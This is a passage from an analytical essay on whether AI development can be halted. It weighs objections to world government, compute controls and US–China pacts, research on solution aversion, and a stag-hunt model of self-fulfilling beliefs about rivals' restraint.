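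Hughes himself wants strong global institutions that would monitor dangerous research worldwide and use sanctions and, as a last resort, military force against violators. But he wants these institutions to make technology safe and share it fairly. Anyone who expects a world government to stop AI has to explain why its citizens would want that.

### Despotism and the lack of a rival

Immanuel Kant wrote the classic warning about a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of republics that kept their sovereignty.

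Part of this argument is outdated because modern communications let a government enforce its laws over any distance. That makes collapse less likely, but it could also help a despot. Wendt replies that a despotic world state would be unstable because people denied equal treatment would keep struggling for it. He adds that the present system is hardly accountable either, since a powerful state can kill foreigners in a war without having to explain itself to them.

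His answer about stability is not very reassuring, because he doesn't say how long the struggle would take. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, addressed this question in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, by asking why the totalitarian states of the 20th century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war to its rivals. In the Soviet Union and China, the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed to total control, and they could see that freer countries were richer and better armed. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans.

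A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so nobody could invade it or flee from it, and its subjects would have no better-governed country to compare it with. Its dictator could also suppress any idea that threatened him, even if this led to stagnation, because he would have no rivals. Other dictators have to tolerate some new ideas to keep their armies and economies competitive. Caplan thought that better surveillance and longer lives for rulers could make a totalitarian world government more durable. He guessed there was a 5 percent chance that one would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

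Caplan's argument counts against using a world government to halt AI, because the power to suppress a technology everywhere is part of what he fears. The risk of tyranny also accumulates over time. If a democratic world government had a 0.1 percent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, the chance of it doing so would be about 2 percent within 20 years and about 63 percent within 1,000 years. An authority that expired after 20 years would therefore be far safer than a permanent one, as long as it gave up its power on schedule.

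Supporters of world government also answer Kant and Caplan by proposing limited designs. Wendt's world state would control only organised violence and leave taxes, schools and culture to its members, who could keep their own armies. Coeckelbergh says global governance need not be undemocratic or resemble a nation state, and mentions councils and agreements as alternatives to a global agency.

Limiting a world government's power would reduce the danger, but if members keep their armies, a strong one may be able to defy it. A government that can overpower its strongest member is restrained only by its own constitution. A pact between the United States and China avoids part of this problem because each power remains an outside check on the other, although neither protects citizens from abuses that suit both governments.

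### Fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of technology could bring about a world state. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would take over the world by talking constantly about existential risk and the need for regulation. He described the choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon as the Christian version of the atomic scientists' slogan "one world or none".

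Thiel's warning does not depend on his theology. Frightened people do give governments emergency powers, and governments often keep them. But the atomic scientists' experience counts against him. They had a terrifying argument, a large following and friends in Congress, yet they did not get a world government or even the Baruch Plan. Thiel's warning is also not evidence that a danger is imaginary, since a would-be tyrant could exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

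Coeckelbergh is also suspicious of people who gain power by warning about AI, but he supports global governance, partly to check AI companies. He worries that talk of superintelligence strengthens people like Sam Altman, who create the problem and then claim to sell the solution. His main argument, which does not rely on extinction, starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a government would live in misery and constant fear of one another. Coeckelbergh says that one could argue the same about states, which might race to develop AI without regard for safety or justice if left to themselves. He grants that national laws already make this picture too bleak, but says that they don't help people in countries without such laws.

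This is a reason to want common rules, but it doesn't show that such rules require a single ruler, and Coeckelbergh doesn't claim that they do.

### Controls on computing power

Other critics object to the surveillance that a halt would require. AIER, a free-market think tank, compares the worldwide surveillance in Bostrom's hypothesis to what the privacy analyst Julian Sanchez calls "turnkey" totalitarianism, a system already in place that a later ruler could use to oppress people.

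In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former adviser to the American government on chip export controls, rejects the idea that humanity must choose between a high risk of extinction and a harmless delay in AI development. He argues that whoever controlled the world's supply of computing power would have enormous political power. If such a regime were set up while democracy is in retreat, its rulers could entrench themselves permanently, and he thinks the result could plausibly be worse than no future at all.

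thedavidsj also disputes the comparison between AI chips and uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can control it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. He spent months looking for a way to block the dangerous ones without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there was probably none. He still supports some export controls, and rules that require sellers to know who their customers are.

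His objection is strongest against controls on how people use chips. It is weaker against MIRI's draft agreement, which would leave small clusters of chips unmonitored. But the monitoring would have to reach more people as algorithms improved, so the political danger grows with the length of a halt, as in Caplan's argument.

### Comparing the dangers

Some people accept all these dangers and still think strong control might be worth it. Huemer (2020) explains why a small risk of extinction can matter so much. He suggests that 100 trillion future lives could follow if humanity would otherwise last another million years. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would then mean losing 100 million lives on average.

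A lasting tyranny would also affect those future lives, so the same reasoning can count against world government. Suppose a world government cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10 percent to 2 percent but added a 10 percent risk of permanent tyranny. It would reduce expected harm only if permanent tyranny were less than 80 percent as bad as extinction. If it added only a 2 percent risk, it would reduce expected harm as long as tyranny were less than four times as bad. Nobody knows the true figures, and Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

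Leaving AI unchecked also risks tyranny. If one government or company won a race to superintelligence, it might gain the unchallenged power that Caplan and Thiel fear, and no constitution would limit it. This risk weakens the case against controls, but it is not a reason to prefer a world government to a pact between rivals.

### What a danger proves about what will happen

If the critics are right that a world government strong enough to halt AI would be worse than the risks of AI, people should not halt progress in that way, but halting it could still be possible.

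The claim that a world government would be terrible implies P4 only if we also assume that people do not create terrible governments. The history of the 20th century shows that they do, and if they didn't, Caplan and Thiel would have nothing to warn about.

The undesirability of world government can still make P4 more likely, because governments that dislike the idea, as Trump's does, will work against it. But a forecast that rests on their opposition is a forecast about their choices. AI progress would then be inevitable only in the conditional sense, and a government that came to fear AI more than it feared a common authority could choose differently.

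The objections also differ in scope. Caplan's objection applies to a permanent government without rivals, and Kant's applies to a state that has absorbed all the others. Someone can accept both and still support a pause that the United States and China enforce on each other.

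## How doubt about world government leads to the belief that AI cannot be stopped

The case for P4 is fairly strong, so the reply to the argument from competition focuses on what people infer from it. Some infer that nobody can stop AI, although a pause of a few years might need much less than a world government.

### Two examples of the inference

An AI safety researcher choosing a next career step gave a friend, Remmelt, a list of cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change the decision if they proved false. One was that AI progress is unstoppable. This depended on another crux, which was that the researcher could not see people coordinating without a world government and mass surveillance. Remmelt, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research, asked whether the researcher would change plans on learning that groups around the world could keep themselves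 from building dangerous AI without either.

The other example comes from an online debate around 2012, in which one participant gave nearly the whole argument from competition. This person wrote that stopping technology everywhere would take some kind of world government, because any country that slowed its progress in computing would rapidly fall behind. They thought political change was so slow that a world government was unlikely within a century, unless somebody built AGI first and used it to gain control. In that case, the world would already face the problem that the halt was supposed to prevent.

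Others in the debate disagreed. One thought a large alliance such as NATO would be enough, because chip factories are so expensive to protect against attack. Another quoted Bostrom's remark that a world government may not be the only stable arrangement that could end progress permanently. Someone suggested that bad economic ideas could slow growth everywhere if all the large governments believed them. The first participant granted that progress might slow, but thought this was very different from stopping the research that leads to AGI.

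These examples show that some people make the inference, but not how many. Both come from a small community that has long discussed the dangers of AI, and its members are more likely than most people to have an opinion about world government.

Someone who doubts that world government will work might argue validly from that doubt to the belief that AI cannot be stopped. They might also reach the belief by overlooking the alternatives, by disliking world government as a remedy, or by treating other people's conduct as fixed. These can be hard for an observer to tell apart, and one person may do several at once.

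### Reasoning from the premises

The participant in the 2012 debate reasoned validly. Someone who assigns a probability of 90 percent to P2 and 95 percent each to P3 and P4 should think AI development is at least 81 percent likely to continue. The evidence on P3 seems to justify lower figures, but people can hold these without bias or confusion.

Remmelt's question is a good test of whether someone is reasoning like this. If the same person came to think P3 had only a 50 percent chance of being true, the 81 percent would fall to 43 percent. That figure is only a minimum, so they might have other grounds for expecting development to continue. But someone who learns about chip inspections and pacts between two powers and keeps the same estimate was probably not relying on P3.

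The safety researcher also made the requirement harder to meet by adding mass surveillance to world government. Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies only if individuals could cause the disaster, and they could not do so with AI as long as training the most capable systems takes huge data centres.

### Overlooking the alternatives

Many people never assess P3 because they think the only options are a world government or no restraint at all. Grace thinks that when people hear "slowing down AI" they tend to imagine either terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement. They don't want to think about terrorism for long, and they don't believe in the agreement, so they drop the subject.

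Grace lists duller possibilities that people could pursue now. Researchers who think their own work might kill everyone could organise and agree not to do it. Funders could move money from building larger models to understanding the existing ones. Journals could check a result and record who found it first, but publish no details. She says the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues used a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany.

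Norms can also spread far beyond the people who believe in them. Grace observes that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people think they look better than modern ones. Rules about polite speech can survive even if few people accept the reasons for them, because anyone who doesn't condemn a violation may be condemned too.

None of this would stop a determined government. Szilard's arrangement kept results from an enemy while the Americans built the bomb. Fashion is an even weaker precedent, because reviving an abandoned style gives a country no military advantage. But someone who has considered only a world government has not shown that these measures combined would fail, or that they could not at least slow development while governments negotiated something stronger.

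People narrow the options in the same way when they dispute who will control AI. Schoemaker discusses *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe fails to secure its own access to frontier AI and can then only become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. He agrees with another critic, Frederike Kaltheuner, that the scenario treats the market as a force of nature when people are still shaping it.

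A world state may come to mind so easily because it is familiar from fiction and history. The alternatives, such as a register of chip sales, are technical and rather dull.

### Disliking the remedy

Dislike of world government could also affect what people believe about AI. Psychologists have studied a similar effect called "solution aversion", in which people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested the idea in four studies of climate change, air pollution and crime.

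According to *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014), a blog post about the research, 60 percent of the Republicans in one study agreed with the science of climate change, compared with about 81 percent of the Democrats. People who expected the proposed remedies to hurt the economy were also more sceptical about the science. This correlation alone proves little, because people who already doubt that the climate is changing will think money spent on it is wasted.

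Campbell and Kay tested whether the proposed remedy for a problem affects belief in the problem. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy for dealing with the warming. Some evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others evaluated a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22 percent of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise at least as much as stated, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

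Another experiment used the effect of air pollution on the lungs instead of climate change, and again people who strongly favoured free markets accepted the science more readily when they liked the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay also looked for the effect among liberals. When the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often the break-ins happen.

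The samples were small, with 120 to 188 people in each experiment. If the climate experiment included 60 Republicans, with 30 reading about each policy, the difference between 22 and 55 percent would have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. The real effect could then be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Campbell and Kay called for studies with larger samples.

Later researchers found similar effects in other settings. In *Not My Pandemic* (2021), an experiment with 438 people, conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the researchers drew attention to government regulations. Liberals were less willing to support emergency approval of vaccines when the researchers emphasised market solutions. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four more experiments on issues that did not initially divide liberals and conservatives. The two groups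 began to disagree about how serious an issue was once the researchers paired it with a liberal or a conservative solution. Two of these three researchers also did the original work, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

These results may have explanations other than motivated reasoning. Some of the Republicans may have used the temperature question to express their opposition to a tax, without changing their minds about the climate. Others may have suspected that whoever proposed the tax had exaggerated the problem to win support for it. That suspicion may be mistaken, but people can distrust a source without wanting to avoid the truth.

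### From climate change to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Participants said how real or serious a problem was, which is a little different from saying whether anyone could solve it. Solution aversion therefore predicts most directly that people who hate the idea of a world government will deny that AI is dangerous. The safety researcher with the list of cruxes did not deny the danger, and presumably went into the field because it seemed real.

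Getting from aversion to fatalism takes a further step. *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* explains solution aversion as a way to avoid the discomfort of accepting a problem while rejecting its solution. Denying the problem removes that discomfort. Deciding that the solution is impossible would too, because nobody has to choose between extinction and a world state if a world state will never exist. The post quotes an email from a climate sceptic who reasons somewhat like this, saying that most sceptics accept that the Earth is warming but think any action against it would be "either ineffective or detrimental". These are quite different objections, and it is suspicious when someone holds both without much caring which is true. But one email about the climate is very little evidence about AI researchers.

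People in AI also have reasons unrelated to world government to dislike a halt, and Grace has heard several of them in conversation. Some hope advanced AI will arrive in time to extend their own lives. Some are grateful for what technology has done and hate to side with the Luddites. Others find creating minds out of mathematics too interesting to give up, or have friends at the AI companies. Anyone with such a reason may find it comforting to believe that AI is coming anyway, since their own work on it would then do no harm.

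Grace noticed that people treat alignment as a worthy challenge but coordination as hopeless, a double standard that may be another sign of bias. Remmelt describes a similar reaction to another researcher's suggestion that AGI might be impossible to make safe. People kept answering that nobody could overcome the capitalist forces behind AI research, so the best anyone could do was work tirelessly for the small chance of aligning AGI with human intentions.

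However, scientists may have an innocent reason to prefer working on alignment to seeking a halt, even if both have the same chance of success. A few hundred researchers can make progress on alignment without anyone's permission, whereas a halt needs the consent of governments and companies that want to continue.

### Treating other people's conduct as fixed

Someone can avoid all these mistakes and still go wrong by forecasting other people's decisions as if they were the weather. Predicting rain does not affect whether it rains, but if the American government decides that China will never stop developing AI, it will act on that belief, and Chinese officials will take those actions into account when they make their own decisions.

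Grace considers a case in which the United States would be willing to restrain its developers but does not dare to, because it expects China to press ahead. China would then be very well placed to reduce the danger, since the United States would agree if China proposed that both slow down. Americans who treat China's conduct as given never consider this, because they ask only what "we" should do and take "we" to mean their own country. Grace had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia for a survey, and perhaps a hundred replied.

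Treating others' conduct as fixed is a mistake for people with a lot of influence over it. One engineer at an AI company has almost no influence on Chinese policy and can sensibly take it as given when choosing a job, but the president of the United States cannot, because American policy is one of the main things China responds to. Thousands of people with a little influence each can make the same mistake by assuming they have none, since together they might have a lot.

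People who feel powerless seem to do less. In *Perceptions of powerlessness are negatively associated with taking action on climate change*, Williams and Jaftha repeated an earlier study under a plan registered in advance, and again found that people who felt more powerless took less action. This is only an association, and inaction may cause the feeling, because people who do nothing about the climate may find it convenient to feel powerless.

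### How the belief can fulfil itself

In a stag hunt, a belief about what a rival will do can be self-fulfilling. With *q* at 0.15 and *p* at 0.24, each of the two powers in the worked example prefers to develop the technology if the other does and to forgo it otherwise. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back.

Let *r* be the probability that a power gives to its rival's restraint. If the power holds back, it loses nothing when the rival also holds back and 25 when the rival develops, so its expected payoff is −25(1 − *r*). If it develops, it loses 5 or 24, and its expected payoff is −5*r* − 24(1 − *r*). Holding back is the better choice when

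−25(1 − *r*) > −5*r* − 24(1 − *r*),

which simplifies to 5*r* > 1 − *r*, or *r* > 1/6.

The threshold is low because misplaced distrust does five times as much harm as misplaced trust. A power that develops the technology when its rival would have held back loses 5 instead of nothing, while a power that holds back when its rival goes ahead loses 25 instead of 24. Holding back is therefore worthwhile even if the rival is much more likely than not to go ahead.

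Suppose each power gives the other a 10 percent chance of holding back. Both develop the technology, both can expect to lose 24, and each sees its low opinion of the other confirmed. If each had put the chance at 20 percent, both would have held back and lost nothing, even with the same character and interests.

So it matters whether people say that AI *probably* won't be stopped or that it *can't* be. A government that thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival will hold back is pessimistic, but in this example it should still hold back too. If it instead believes that nothing can stop AI, it will see no chance of the rival holding back and will develop AI itself.

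Other assumptions raise the threshold a good deal. In Grace's version of the game, building carries an even chance of destroying everyone. A player then loses 1 by building alone, 6 if both build, and 10 by holding back while the other builds. The table compares her game with three versions of the worked example:

| Game | Cost of misplaced trust | Cost of misplaced distrust | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
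|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.15, *p* = 0.24 | 1 | 5 | 17 percent |
| *q* = 0.15, *p* = 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 50 percent |
| *q* = 0.12, *p* = 0.15 | 7 | 2 | 78 percent |
| Grace's game, even chance of doom | 4 | 1 | 80 percent |

In the bottom two rows, even a fairly optimistic government would develop the technology. A 30 percent chance of restraint leads to the same decision there as no chance, so exaggerating "unlikely" to "impossible" does no extra harm. In Grace's game, players need less confidence in each other when the danger is greater. If the chance of doom rose from 50 to 60 percent, the confidence a player needs in the other would fall from 80 to 50 percent.

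The belief that AI cannot be stopped can fulfil itself only if each power's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, building AI is the best choice whatever the rival does, and if the technology is dangerous enough, forgoing it is always best, so the belief changes nothing in either case. Nobody knows whether the United States and China are between these two extremes.

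Grace concludes that doing nothing in the mere hope that a racing rival will stop doesn't necessarily make sense, but that combining restraint with communication seems a good strategy in theory. However, even a power that intends to develop the technology has a reason to promise restraint, because it loses 5 instead of 24 if its rival holds back. A sensible rival will therefore discount the promise. Inspections would raise *r* in a way that promises cannot.

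A self-fulfilling belief is also hard to detect afterwards. If both powers develop AI because each thought the other would, the outcome will look the same as if nothing could have prevented it. The American atomic bomb is a partial example, since a mistaken belief about Germany sped up its development, and its existence then gave the Soviet Union a much stronger reason to want one. Someone who knew only that both countries built the bomb might conclude that the race was inevitable.

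### What the sceptics can answer

People who think that AI cannot be stopped have several good answers to these criticisms. The simplest is that someone who dislikes world government, ignores the alternatives and feels powerless could still be making an accurate forecast. The political evidence of 2026 mostly supports that forecast. Trump says that he will not let anything stifle superintelligence, and no country with leading AI developers has proposed stopping those developers.

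Many of them also never think about world government. Barnett and colleagues point instead to how inventions build on each other. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety. He expected any attempt to slow AI by regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. A world government would not solve that problem, since the same voters might elect it. The people who told Remmelt's acquaintance that nobody could overcome capitalism were making a similar point about money. If most believers have reasons like these, refuting P3 would change few minds.

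Doubt about world government does not always lead to the belief that AI cannot be stopped. MIRI has designed a halt that relies on two powers and their allies rather than a world government, and Grace argues that coordination does not usually require one. Remmelt shares the doubt about a central authority, or at least does not count on one, but his conclusion is the opposite of that reached by the researcher with the list of cruxes. Something else must explain why one person gives up and another campaigns, perhaps their beliefs about P3 or their temperaments.

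Advocates of a halt also have motives that can bias them. Kafka and colleagues found that people also exaggerate a problem when they like the proposed solution, an effect they call "solution attraction". Someone who already wants to break the power of large technology companies may find the case for extinction from AI more convincing than it is. Someone who greatly fears AI may also overestimate the chance of stopping it, because they would otherwise despair. Remmelt suspects that superintelligence may be impossible to control. Anyone who believes that has to hope for a halt, since safety research would not help.

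Motives therefore cannot decide the matter for either side. Asking what evidence would change a person's mind is more useful. A sceptic could say what kind of successful inspection would make them think a halt is possible, and an advocate could say how many failed negotiations would make them give up.

### Surveys of what people expect

Surveys show that many people expect a technology they do not want. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from autumn 2025. According to a longer analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025), 30 percent think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but very few think nobody ever will. At least some opponents must therefore expect someone to develop it anyway. Half of Americans think that developers will build expert-level AI with minimal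 safeguards.

The institute refers to the "perceived inevitability" of advanced AI, which goes somewhat beyond its findings. A person can expect developers to build superhuman AI and still think that governments could prevent it. More respondents thought that technical limits or the government would prevent superhuman AI than thought so of expert-level AI, though a majority expected both kinds to be developed. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, which is a reason to look carefully at how it describes its results.

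Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans hold this view, but that figure does not show whether people think anyone could slow AI down.

No known survey measures whether doubt about world government leads people to believe that AI cannot be stopped. The two forum discussions and the experiments on other subjects make the link plausible, but they cannot show how common it is.

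An experiment like Campbell and Kay's could test whether doubt about world government leads people to believe that AI cannot be stopped. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. They would tell the first group that halting AI would require a world government, the second that it would require an agreement between the United States and China with inspections of data centres, and the third nothing about the method. Everyone would then estimate how dangerous AI is, how likely a halt is, and whether a halt is possible.

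People who heard nothing about the method might be as pessimistic as those who heard about a world government, while people who heard about inspections might be more hopeful. That would suggest many people overlook the alternatives until somebody mentions them. If hearing about a world government made AI seem less dangerous, mainly to people who dislike the idea of one, that would be solution aversion. If all three groups gave the same answers, the sceptics would have good evidence that the belief has little to do with world government.
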